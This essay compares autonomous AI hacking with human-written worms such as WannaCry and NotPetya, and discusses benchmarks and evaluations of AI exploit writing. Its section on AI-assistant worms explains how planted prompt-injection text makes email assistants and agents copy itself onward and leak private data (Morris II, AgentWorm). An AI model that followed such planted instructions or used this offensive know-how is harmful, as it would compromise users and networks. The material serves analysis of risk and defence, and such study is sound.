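# Comparing autonomous AI hacking with human-written computer viruses: what "superhuman" would mean and how to test it

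## Viruses, worms and what is being compared

Malware is software that acts against the interests of the person whose computer it runs on. Viruses and worms are the kinds of malware that spread, and people have been writing them for more than forty years. Once released, a worm runs without anyone picking its next target or correcting its mistakes. Slammer in 2003 and WannaCry in 2017 each spread around the world this way. More recently, AI systems have begun to break into computers with little human direction. The question is whether an AI system running with no human direction could now do better than such worms at breaking in, spreading and staying undetected.

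### The basic terms

In *Computer Viruses* (1987), the computer scientist Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. When someone runs an infected program, the virus runs with that person's permissions and infects whatever that person is allowed to change. If a second user then runs one of the first user's infected programs, the virus spreads to the second user's files. A virus can therefore spread along any chain of shared programs. The definition doesn't require a virus to do harm, and one of Cohen's examples asks permission and then compresses files to save disk space.

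Cohen did not count programs that merely travel through networks as viruses, and he called the confusion a common misconception. In everyday speech, though, "virus" now loosely means any malware that spreads. The programs that matter most for a comparison with AI are mostly worms. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines a worm as malware that can move from one computer to another without the attacker having to compromise each one separately. Only some worms need a victim to do something, such as open an attachment.

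A worm needs a way into the systems it infects. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain access or control. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit take different skills, so an AI system can be good at one and poor at the other. Halstead and Righetti judge that the leading models were strong at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them from July 2025 to January 2026, before exploit writing improved sharply during 2026.

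A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about, so no patch exists. An n-day is one that the vendor has known about for n days. The payload is the part of the malware that produces its final effect.

WannaCry illustrates all of these. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed an exploit for a Windows vulnerability, which was a zero-day until Microsoft learned of it. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, and WannaCry was using it within two months. By then the flaw was an n-day. A patch had been available for months (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*), but many owners had not installed it. The payload encrypted the victim's files. WannaCry was a worm because it carried the exploit and payload to other machines by itself, but it was not a virus in Cohen's strict sense because it did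 not insert copies of itself into other programs.

Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for exploits as powerful as the one WannaCry used. An elite exploit needs no action from the user, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gives administrator rights or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems. They consider developing such exploits the main technical obstacle to creating a destructive worm, much harder than the rest of the work.

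### Three readings of the comparison

The claim that an AI system outdoes human-written malware could mean that the AI wrote better malware, that it ran a better attack, or that it was itself a better worm.

On the authorship reading, an AI writes the malware and someone releases it, after which it runs as an ordinary program with no AI inside. Halstead and Righetti study only this case. They exclude worms that can rewrite their own code after release as an agent would, and ask how much more damage worms would do if AI let more people develop elite exploits. Something close to this case has already happened. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google says AI-powered cyberattacks are already here*, reports that Google identified what it believes is the first zero-day exploit that attackers developed with AI assistance. This reading requires the AI to write the malware, though, and "assistance" leaves open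 how much of the work people did. The reading allows a fair comparison because AI-written and human-written worms are the same kind of program once released. One could in principle count how many machines each infects on identical networks.

On the operator reading, the AI takes the place of a human team. It examines the target network, tries something, reads the result and decides what to do next. There is good evidence that AI models can do this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on realistic simulations of a corporate network. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that both could consistently take over the whole network, in attacks that AISI estimates would take human experts several working days. The natural human counterpart in such a test is a team of intruders. A worm is only a partial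 counterpart, in that it also breaks in and moves from machine to machine.

On the remaining reading, the AI itself spreads. The malware carries a model with it, or finds computers on which to run one, and generates an attack for each machine it encounters. Guan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto, built such a worm and tested it on an isolated network. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of exploits chosen by its author, so patching the vulnerabilities they use has been enough to stop it. Defenders can't rely on this against a worm that generates its attacks as it spreads, because there is no fixed set of vulnerabilities to patch.

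GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on the AISI network shows why the readings need separate scores. The model did very well as an operator but did not act as a worm at all, because taking over the network did not involve moving the model into it. A model that directs an attack from outside can no longer choose the next step if its connection is cut, whereas Slammer did not depend on such a connection. The result also doesn't settle whether the model can write a better worm than people can, since the task was to take over one network, not to produce a program that would take over others in the model's absence. The Toronto worm, by contrast, copied itself from machine to machine using a model small enough for a single graphics processor, and nobody would claim that such a model is the best hacker available.

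### Worms that spread through AI assistants

"AI worm" can also mean a piece of text that passes from one AI assistant to another. Assistants that run on large language models read emails, web pages and chat messages, and the models do not reliably distinguish text they should obey from text they should treat only as information. An attacker can therefore sometimes take control of an assistant by planting instructions in a message it reads, which is called prompt injection. The planted text spreads if it also tells the assistant to repeat it in outgoing messages.

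*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Stav Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated this with a worm called Morris II. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and later fetch the relevant ones to help write new mail. When an assistant fetches the poisoned message, it copies the message into a new email, along with private details from the victim's correspondence, and the recipient's assistant stores it in turn. The experiment used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose internal email became a standard research collection. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant.

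*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment shows such a worm is feasible, but that it took place in a controlled set-up and is not evidence of a worm spreading through public email. "Zero-click" here means only that the recipient need not open anything. The assistant must still index, fetch and process the message automatically. Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that, in their main tests, caught every instance of the worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.

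Later work moved from email assistants to agents, which can run commands and edit files. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent program, on a closed testbed. A single message could start the infection. The agent wrote the attacker's text into its own configuration file, followed it at every restart and passed it on to other agents in shared chat channels. Across 2,250 trials with five language models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time, and chains of infection ran up to five hops. The chains weakened mostly because the models garbled the text as they relayed it. OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which shuts the agent off from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely. However, none of the public configurations the researchers examined had switched on the controls that would break the cycle. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*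 (2026) describes a worm that crosses between different agent programs by hiding in files that the agents save and later reload.

Text worms need different things from a target than Slammer or WannaCry did. Zhang and colleagues exclude conventional software exploits from their attack. Their worm, AgentWorm, can spread only where a susceptible assistant is running, while WannaCry needed an unpatched copy of Windows and no AI. AgentWorm is still closer than WannaCry to the original idea of a virus, because it alters the file that governs another program's behaviour so that the file contains a copy of the worm. Cohen had already argued in 1987 that there is no fundamental distinction between data and program, because information has meaning only in how something interprets it.

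Morris II and AgentWorm provide little evidence about whether AI can beat human malware authors, because people devised the attacks and the language model was the victim and the carrier. It seems best to count both as human-written malware for a new kind of host. If an AI system designed a text worm by itself, that worm would fall under the authorship reading, like any other AI-written program.

### Earlier versions of the idea

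The idea that software might become a dangerous hacker without general intelligence is not new. *Nonsuperintelligent AI threat*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, imagined a virus that could read the programs on a computer, see how they handle input from the internet and work out how to make them run code of its choosing. The post observed that viruses had historically been annoyances, and asked how much smarter one would have to be to do harm on the scale of a planet-wide electromagnetic pulse. That question is the nearest thing to a virus-based yardstick in the early discussion, but it concerns the size of the harm and doesn't specify which virus a program must beat or how to tell when it has.

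Program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs, suggested a way to build such a virus. If a learning system wrote candidate programs and were told only whether each one took over another machine, it would have little to learn from, because nearly every attempt would fail. If it also got credit for partial success, it could improve gradually, and each newly infected machine could add computing power to the search. On this view, the main limitation of existing viruses is that they copy themselves but do not adapt.

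Some existing worms do change. Halstead and Righetti list Conficker as a polymorphic worm, one that alters its own code after release, and Cohen's definition allowed for evolved copies from the start. But a worm can keep varying its code without learning anything about the machine it is attacking, and real viruses lacked the imagined one's ability to reason about its target.

The phrase "superhuman hacking" has usually involved a comparison with people. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a ten-hour contest, with a $2 million prize, in which AI systems attacked one another's software while protecting their own. According to Harvard Magazine (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier saw in the contest a glimpse of a near future in which AIs could find and exploit flaws with superhuman speed, scope, scale and sophistication. The essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of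 Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) uses the same four qualities. It argues that AI agents rival and sometimes surpass elite human hackers in sophistication, and that an agent needs to excel in only one of the four to be useful.

Their examples support speed and scale better than sophistication. One AI company submitted more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months, and the seven teams in a later DARPA contest together found 54 in four hours of computing time. These counts do not show that any single find was beyond a good human researcher, and Schneier, Adkins and Evron themselves expect the most skilled people to keep an edge for now. Scale still matters, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once, so an agent that is merely competent at each target may do what no human team could. Whether that makes it superhuman depends on which of the four qualities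 is meant, not on how it compares with malware.

There appears to be no agreed standard that defines superhuman hacking by comparison with viruses or worms.

### Why use malware as the yardstick

A comparison with human hackers is difficult because the result depends on which hackers are used, how many, how long they may work and with what tools. AISI's figure of several working days is an estimate of how long experts would need. A worm raises fewer of these difficulties because people stopped contributing to it on the day of release, and it then ran without them, as an autonomous AI system is supposed to do. However, a worm's authors made the important decisions in advance, sometimes with a great deal of time and money, whereas an AI agent makes many of its decisions during the attack. This difference is arguably what makes the comparison interesting.

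Worms also leave a public record. A program that infects a large part of the internet is hard to hide, and researchers can take copies of it apart, whereas a spy agency's best operation may never come to light. Halstead and Righetti find that from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. An infection count from 2003 is therefore not a fair target for a system attacking computers in 2026. The record also contains only the malware that somebody found. This probably matters little when comparing how well malware spreads, but it matters a lot when comparing how well it stays hidden, because the most successful human work may be missing.

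A comparison with a past worm is easier to interpret than an ordinary test score, because people can at least try to measure the damage the worm did. Halstead and Righetti point out that it is hard to say whether a weak result on a cyber evaluation means a model is safe, or whether a strong one means it is too dangerous. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya, a destructive worm that Russia aimed at Ukraine later in 2017, about $10 billion, though they also found many published figures for worm damage unreliable.

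Damage is a poor measure of skill. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's creators had tried to limit the harm to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that, with modest changes to the code, either attack could plausibly have cost on the order of $100 billion. An AI-written worm might do more damage than WannaCry only because it lacked a kill switch.

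It can also be unclear whose skill a worm represents. The NSA, one of the best-resourced attackers in the world, developed the exploit that made WannaCry so effective, and other people built the worm around it after it leaked. An AI system that had to match WannaCry from scratch would need the skills of both groups, but its task would be much easier if it could start from the leaked exploit.

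## The human record: which malware sets the bar

Anyone who claims that an AI system outdoes human-written malware has to name the programs it outdoes (the reference malware). Eight programs released between 1988 and 2025 are the obvious candidates, and their strengths were very different.

### The candidates

The oldest example is the Morris worm, which Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released in November 1988. It spread between Unix machines without any help from their users. The usual estimate is that it infected about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. It had several independent ways into a machine, so closing one did not stop it.

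ILOVEYOU (2000) reached more computers than any of the others, infecting about 50 million within ten days. It arrived as an email attachment that, when opened, corrupted the user's documents and mailed itself onward. Calleja and colleagues (2018), whose figures Halstead and Righetti use, estimate that it took two person-weeks to write.

Slammer (2003) spread the fastest. It infected most of the machines it could reach within about ten minutes, but it could reach only about 75,000. It had no malicious payload, and the damage came from the traffic it generated. Conficker (2008) infected about 10 million computers without any action from their users and joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Its makers never used the botnet for a major attack, apparently because they feared prosecution.

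Stuxnet (2010) was the most precise. The United States and Israel built it to damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. It spread to around 100,000 other computers by the usual count, but its payload activated only where it found the control systems used at that facility. Estimates of its development cost range from $3 million to $20 million. The whole operation, which included human spies and mock centrifuges for testing, cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

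The remaining candidates are WannaCry and NotPetya, which two states released in 2017, and Shai-Hulud, which has spread through shared software packages since September 2025.

Most of the infection counts in the table below come from Halstead and Righetti, as do the damage estimates for WannaCry and NotPetya. The damage figures for ILOVEYOU, Slammer and Conficker come from *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), which selected them from published estimates. They are not adjusted for inflation and are much less reliable.

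| Malware | Year | Author | Systems infected | User action needed? | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 1988 | Graduate student | About 6,000 | No | No reliable figure |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Individual | About 50 million | Yes, opening an attachment | $15 billion |
| Slammer | 2003 | Probably an individual | Over 75,000 | No | $1 billion |
| Conficker | 2008 | Criminal group | About 10 million | No | $9.1 billion |
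| Stuxnet | 2010 | United States and Israel | About 100,000 | Often, connecting a USB drive | Small in money, but it broke centrifuges |
| WannaCry | 2017 | North Korea | About 230,000 | No | $1–4 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | Russia | About 670,000 | No | About $10 billion |
| Shai-Hulud | 2025 | Criminal group or groups | Over 500 software packages in the first wave | Yes, installing a package | No total |

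### The list of 17 major worms

The closest thing to a systematic record is a list of 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017, which Halstead and Righetti adapted from a dataset that cyber-risk researcher Tom Johansmeyer published in 2024. A worm was included if it hit a significant number of companies and a public source claimed it caused more than $800 million in damage. "Significant" was not precisely defined, but more than 25 companies would certainly have counted.

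Halstead and Righetti count only five of the 17 as using elite exploits, which take control of widely used systems without any user action. The five are Nimda (2001), Sasser (2004), Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya. Ten of the others relied on people opening what they received by email. Code Red (2001) and Slammer needed no user action but did not meet the definition, in Slammer's case because it could reach so few systems. Most of the famous worms are therefore poor evidence of skill at breaking into computers. An AI system could have written something like ILOVEYOU without being able to find a software flaw.

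Thirteen of the 17 worms appeared by the end of 2004. Storm Worm followed in 2007 and Conficker in 2008, but no others appeared until 2017. Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline to better security. Microsoft introduced email filtering and regular patches in 2003, and said the next year that its filter was stopping more than 90% of spam. After it made patching the default for Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. Malware also took more work to write. Calleja and colleagues found that the average program in their sample took about one person-month in 2000 and about ten in 2018.

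The decline is probably real, although the list depends on published damage claims, which may be exaggerated. Halstead and Righetti see no reason why exaggeration should have grown or shrunk over the years. This isn't entirely convincing, since many of the early claims came from a single consultancy, Mi2g, about twenty years ago. If fewer firms published such figures later, fewer worms would have qualified for the list. However, the infection counts come from other sources and also show a decline. At least six worms from 2000 to 2003 infected more than a million systems each, and neither of the 2017 worms did.

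The damage figures are much less reliable. Johansmeyer collected 93 estimates from 20 sources for 24 major cyber events, not all of them worms. Ten of the events had only one estimate or several copies of the same one, and many of the sources were popular articles listing the worst viruses of all time. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, the only range he found was $250 million to "several billion". He chose $1 billion and described the choice as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". Estimates of the SoBig worm's damage from speakers and documents at a single congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

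Because of these problems, sources disagree even about which malware cost the most. On Johansmeyer's figures, nine earlier worms cost more than NotPetya after inflation, led by SoBig and MyDoom at about $73 billion each. Johansmeyer's *Surprising stats* rejects the common description of NotPetya as the costliest cyberattack in history. Halstead and Righetti think that WannaCry and NotPetya may have been the most damaging ever, and that the figures for SoBig and MyDoom are far too high. The evidence for NotPetya's cost is better than the evidence for SoBig's, but that doesn't show that NotPetya cost more. Nobody knows what SoBig cost, so it would be unwise to choose reference malware by cost.

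Choosing malware by cost also leaves out some of the most skilful work. Johansmeyer's 2024 dataset put Stuxnet's cost at $2.9 billion, but Halstead and Righetti could not trace that figure and removed Stuxnet because they doubt that it cost as much as $800 million. The list also omits Flame, which had some features of a worm and spied on targets in the Middle East, and EternalRocks, which appeared in 2017 and used seven leaked NSA tools, compared with WannaCry's two. Some observers considered EternalRocks more complex than WannaCry, but it had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks. The Morris worm is too early for the list, and Shai-Hulud is too recent.

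### WannaCry and NotPetya

The NSA developed EternalBlue, the exploit used in both of the 2017 worms, by 2012 at the latest. According to press reports, its analysts spent nearly a year finding the vulnerability and writing the code. The agency then used the exploit for espionage and counterterrorism for at least five years. Sometime before 2017, the Shadow Brokers stole it and other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. WannaCry appeared on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June.

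Both teams had started before the leak. Security researchers found a version of WannaCry in February 2017 that had no means of spreading, and the Russian group behind NotPetya began work in December 2016 and may have had the NSA exploits by February. The two months between the leak and the attacks therefore show how quickly a state team could add a powerful exploit to malware it was already building, not how long it takes to write a worm from nothing.

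WannaCry encrypted files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to restore them. According to Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, it spread across 150 countries, and its victims included hospitals in the UK's National Health Service. It infected about 230,000 systems in about seven hours before Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found its kill switch. The worm checked whether a certain gibberish web address led to a live page before encrypting a machine, and left the files alone if it did. Hutchins registered the address for a small fee. Encryption then slowed greatly but didn't stop, partly because some networks had blocked the address, so the worm couldn't reach it.

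It is unclear why WannaCry's developers included the check. Hutchins has suggested that the worm escaped before they had finished it, which would also explain its other faults, such as the lack of any way to tell which victim had sent a ransom payment. WannaCry used one of the best exploits ever made public, but the rest of the program was rather poorly made.

NotPetya was better made. The Russian attackers started by compromising M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. The worm then spread within each organisation's network but not from one network to another, which was meant to keep the damage in Ukraine. It could take passwords from one machine and use them to log in to others, including machines that had Microsoft's patch. Its ransom demand was probably a disguise, because nobody could recover their data by paying.

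NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine through foreign companies whose Ukrainian offices were connected to the rest of their networks. The shipping firm Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine, and the worm spread from there into its global network. It also hit many Russian companies.

The infection counts for WannaCry and NotPetya are uncertain. Atlas Magazine's *Cyber-attacks, a worrisome risk for insurers and reinsurers* gives more than 300,000 computers for WannaCry. The figure of 670,000 for NotPetya rests mainly on one anonymous expert in Ukraine, who estimated 500,000 infections there from what he saw while helping large companies recover. Halstead and Righetti scaled his estimate up to a worldwide total using a security company's finding that three quarters of all infections were in Ukraine.

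The estimate of NotPetya's damage has a firmer basis. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight non-Ukrainian firms. They then compared those firms' customers with similar companies that did not buy from them, and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. These figures could overstate the harm, since competitors may have picked up some of the lost sales, or understate it, since they leave out governments and every Ukrainian company. A cruder method, which starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti trust the academic study more and settle on about $10 billion.

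They found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's cost. Their figure of about $1 billion scales up the losses of English hospitals to the whole world, and they have little confidence in it. Their upper figure of $4 billion assumes that each WannaCry infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, although WannaCry did less harm to the machines it infected. Atlas Magazine puts the total at $4 billion to $8 billion.

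Halstead and Righetti reach their worst-case figure of about $100 billion, for a version of either worm released in 2017, from several directions:

- If WannaCry had had no kill switch, had faced no patched machines and had kept growing at its early rate, another 2 to 13 hours would have brought the damage to somewhere between $6 billion and $3.9 trillion.
- If NotPetya had cost the whole world the same share of GDP that the finance minister claimed for Ukraine, the total would have been $408 billion.
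- If it had destroyed 5% of the world's computers, as one official said it did in Ukraine, replacing them would have cost $25 billion by their calculation, although the inputs they list multiply to $50 billion.
- The insurance market Lloyd's (2019) imagined a similar worm that arrives by email and arrived at $85 billion to $193 billion.

The highest of these numbers are not believable. No worm keeps doubling for long, because it runs out of new machines to infect and defenders disconnect their systems. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to infections, since a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to close for the day. For these reasons Halstead and Righetti doubt totals above $100 billion, and especially those above $200 billion. Their figure of $17,000 per infected computer for NotPetya may also be too high, since Lloyd's assumed a cost of about $2,600.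 The estimate concerns the computers of 2017, and is best read as a sign that the exploit could have done far more damage than it did.

The 2017 attacks are also some evidence of how hard it is to write a worm once a powerful exploit is available. Anyone could download EternalBlue after it leaked on 14 April, and some of the many thousands of capable individual hackers presumably wanted to cause chaos. Yet states carried out both major attacks. Halstead and Righetti take this as a sign that the rest of the work is not trivial, though they still think it is much easier than developing the exploit. EternalRocks makes this inference less certain, because someone built it within about a month of the leak and nobody knows how many people that took.

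### Shai-Hulud

Shai-Hulud shows that people can still write successful worms without a leaked government exploit, even though worms have declined since 2005. It spreads through npm, the main public registry from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches their machine for login credentials, then publishes infected versions of other packages in that developer's name, as NCSC NZ's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) describes. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) attributes the spread to stolen credentials and automated publishing, so the worm did not need a sophisticated exploit.

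The security company Socket disclosed the first wave on 15 September 2025. Within about a week, the wave had compromised more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Fortinet dates a second version to 24 November, and DefendEdge's *Major Web Attacks* counts 796 packages in that wave. In February 2026, a smaller worm appeared in 19 packages whose names imitated popular tools. Researchers could not tell whether it was a descendant of the earlier worm or a copy, and Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) described such worms as still rare.

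They soon became less rare. On 19 May 2026 attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026) attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP and reports that OpenAI was among the companies exposed. Another variant, ChainDrop, followed in August. In September the May program turned up unchanged in four more packages. It got past npm's new malware scanner even though its digital fingerprint had been public for months, according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. It got through more because the scanner failed than because the worm was skillfully written.

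Shai-Hulud is hard to compare with the older worms because nobody knows how many computers it has infected. The published counts are of packages, and one package may have no users or millions. Even these counts sometimes disagree. On the same day in August, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 400 packages and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than 1,300. The two billion installs measure how popular the packages normally are, not how many people received the infected versions.

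The best available figure for victims comes from the May wave. The malware used stolen credentials to create public code repositories under its victims' accounts, all with the same description. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) reported more than 2,500 of these repositories, which the security company StepSecurity treats as a lower bound on the number of systems the malware stole from. That is far fewer than ILOVEYOU infected, but the victims were developers, whose credentials can give access to many other systems.

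Shai-Hulud has the advantage of having succeeded against the defences of 2025 and 2026, which are the ones an AI system would face. But unlike the older worms, it may not be a purely human achievement. Programmers, including criminals, had AI coding tools by then, and it is hard to tell from a finished program who or what wrote it.

### No program is best at everything

Slammer was the fastest of the eight but did nothing to the machines it infected. Stuxnet was precise and well hidden but not meant to spread everywhere. ILOVEYOU reached the most computers, but it did so by tricking users, without a technical break-in. WannaCry had an excellent exploit, but anyone could switch it off by registering a domain name.

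Some of these strengths are hard to combine. A worm as fast as Slammer floods the networks it travels through, so people notice it within minutes, and a worm designed to stay hidden has to spread slowly or selectively. No human team has written a program with Slammer's speed, Conficker's reach and Stuxnet's stealth, so requiring an AI system to beat all three at once would set the bar higher than any human team has reached. But it would mean little if an AI-written worm beat a famous one only on its weakest feature, for instance by carrying a more harmful payload than Slammer's.

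It seems best to compare each ability with different malware. For breaking in, the natural choices are EternalBlue, as WannaCry and NotPetya used it, and the set of exploits in Stuxnet. Slammer is the reference for speed, and Conficker for how widely malware can spread without user action. For staying hidden, the best candidates are state espionage and sabotage tools, which the list of 17 leaves out. An AI system could be superhuman at one ability and mediocre at another, which a single verdict would not show.

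### Comparing different eras

ILOVEYOU infected more than 200 times as many systems as WannaCry, but that does not make it the better program. It reached people who had no reason to distrust an attachment and whose email passed through little or no filtering. It also had ten days to reach its total, whereas WannaCry's count covers about seven hours. A version of WannaCry adapted to the computers of 2000 and released that year would probably have done far better than the original did in 2017.

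Ranking worms by the share of vulnerable machines they infected changes the order completely, but it is hardly fairer than ranking them by the raw number of infections. Slammer ranks near the top because it infected most of a small population. WannaCry ranks low because it reached fewer than one in a thousand of the about 400 million computers that ran the affected versions of Windows. But many of those computers already had the patch, though nobody knows exactly how many, and the kill switch cut the attack short.

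Another option is to compare results with effort. ILOVEYOU looks remarkable by this measure, because it took one person two weeks and caused 50 million infections. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry could have taken anywhere from three person-months to about two person-years, excluding the NSA's work on the exploit. But the difference mostly reflects how much easier attacks were in 2000.

Adjusting a historical count this way can't turn it into a target for AI. An AI-written worm that infected a million well-defended computers in 2026 would fall far short of ILOVEYOU's total but would be much more impressive. An AI system that beat ILOVEYOU on a simulated network from 2000 would show very little. The human-written program and the AI have to be tested on the same machines with the same defences, and even then an old worm is at a disadvantage because it was written for computers that have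 since changed.

### Malware that nobody found

The NSA used EternalBlue for at least five years before a theft exposed it to the public. Other tools of the same quality may be in use now without appearing on any list. Halstead and Righetti searched a Google database of zero-day exploits that researchers had caught in real attacks, and found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. They used an AI model for the search, and nobody outside has checked the results. They expect the true numbers to be higher. Attackers may have had more such exploits in 2025, or defenders may have become better at catching them.

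This gap in the record matters mainly for stealth. Even Stuxnet, which is renowned for its concealment, is known only because researchers found it. Known cases therefore give only a minimum for what people have achieved. An AI-written program that stayed hidden longer than any malware on record would beat the best that anyone had caught, but undetected human-written programs might have done better.

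An undetected intrusion by an AI system would also be missing from the record, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that AI systems are worse than people at staying hidden.

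## Intrusion: finding and using a way in

To break into a computer, an intruder has to find a vulnerability and write an exploit that uses it. The NSA did both to create EternalBlue, the exploit used in WannaCry and NotPetya. Breaking into an organisation usually takes a third task, because the first machine an intruder reaches seldom holds what the intruder wants. This task involves gaining higher permissions, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AI systems are not equally good at all three tasks, so each task needs its own score.

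### What an elite exploit has to do

Halstead and Righetti call an exploit elite if it requires no user action, allows remote control, gains administrator rights or higher, and affects more than 10 million systems. The first criterion is stricter than some definitions of "zero-click" because it excludes attacks that start when someone visits a web page. The third excludes exploits that gain only the permissions of a sandboxed application, which can access very little, or of an ordinary user, leaving those that reach administrator or system level.

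High permissions let a worm do more damage. NotPetya had system-level permissions, so it could corrupt the records a computer needs to start up as well as the user's files, which made many machines very hard or impossible to restore. Administrator rights also help malware spread through a local network.

EternalBlue meets all four criteria. It attacked a Windows file-sharing service that accepted connections from other computers, so the victim didn't have to do anything and the attacker needed no password. It let the attacker run any code at system level. About 400 million computers, forty times the threshold, were vulnerable before Microsoft's patch.

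These criteria describe what an exploit can do but not how hard it was to make. EternalBlue attacked a file-sharing protocol that dated from 1983, and it needed no other exploit. Software now confines programs much more tightly, and Halstead and Righetti think an attacker would probably have to chain three or four exploits to get the same power. An AI system that matched EternalBlue against fully updated software in 2026 would therefore have done something harder than what the NSA did in 2012.

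It might have done something that people can also do. Halstead and Righetti attribute the elite exploits that researchers have caught since 2020 to the United States and its allies, to companies that sell spyware to governments, and to one independent security researcher, Orange Tsai. He has won several hacking competitions and isn't typical, but his example shows that developing such exploits doesn't always take a state agency.

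### What exploits cost people to make

Exploit prices give a rough idea of how difficult people find this work. Software companies pay bug bounties to researchers who report flaws to them. Apple and Google offer between $100,000 and $1 million for an exploit that takes full control of one type of device without user action. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay more, and Halstead and Righetti give a top price of $7 million in one place and $9 million in another. Spyware companies keep the exploit and charge customers $100,000 to $800,000 per infected device. Halstead and Righetti conclude that an elite exploit is worth on the order of $10 million.

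Their best argument from these prices is that if hobbyist hackers or individual professionals could make elite exploits, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse. They estimate that there are about a million such hobbyists and 10,000 to 100,000 such professionals. The 4 experts and 13 forecasters they surveyed also thought that an individual hacker almost certainly could not develop an elite exploit within a year, while a leading state almost certainly could. The respondents disagreed widely about states such as North Korea and Iran, for which the experts' answers ranged from a 1–5% chance to more than 50%.

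Price has serious problems as a measure of difficulty, though. Buyers often can't test an exploit before paying for it, because the seller would have to hand it over first, so they offer less than a good one is worth. In an extreme case, the Shadow Brokers auctioned stolen NSA tools in 2016, asking for $560 million and receiving bids of about $1,000, because nobody knew what was in the collection or whether the sellers would deliver it. Prices also depend on what buyers can do with an exploit. One broker's highest offer was $3 million in 2019 and has at least doubled since. Better security probably explains some of that increase, but people can also make more money from breaking into computers than they used to.

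Development cost is a better comparison for an AI system, although the evidence is thin. Analysts spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, but nobody outside the NSA knows how many worked on it. Halstead and Righetti calculated the cost for one, three and five analysts and got a range of $182,000 to $910,000, or roughly $250,000 to $1.3 million in 2026 dollars. The estimate leaves out any searches that found nothing, which could have cost more than the one that succeeded.

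### Mythos Preview as an exploit writer

AI exploit writing improved sharply in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April and initially gave only to about 150 vetted organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of Anthropic's own researchers.

The most quoted result concerns the web browser Firefox. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a number of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Anthropic then asked the model to turn these flaws into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. In another 29 attempts, it gained some control over the processor but did not finish the exploit.

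This is a large improvement on one task, but the 181 exploits probably include many repeat successes on the same flaws, because Opus 4.6 had found only 22 security flaws in Firefox. Mozilla had also patched the flaws in the next version of Firefox. The target was a test program that imitated part of the browser without its sandbox or other protections, so these exploits would not have taken over the computer of someone using Firefox.

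Anthropic runs a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects. The model gets one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and researchers grade the worst crash it causes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused a couple of hundred crashes at tiers 1 and 2, one at tier 3 and none above. Mythos Preview caused 595 at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs (tier 5). This test is the more informative of the two because it separates flaws that only crash a program from flaws that let an attacker in. Even Mythos Preview turned few of its crashes into a way in.

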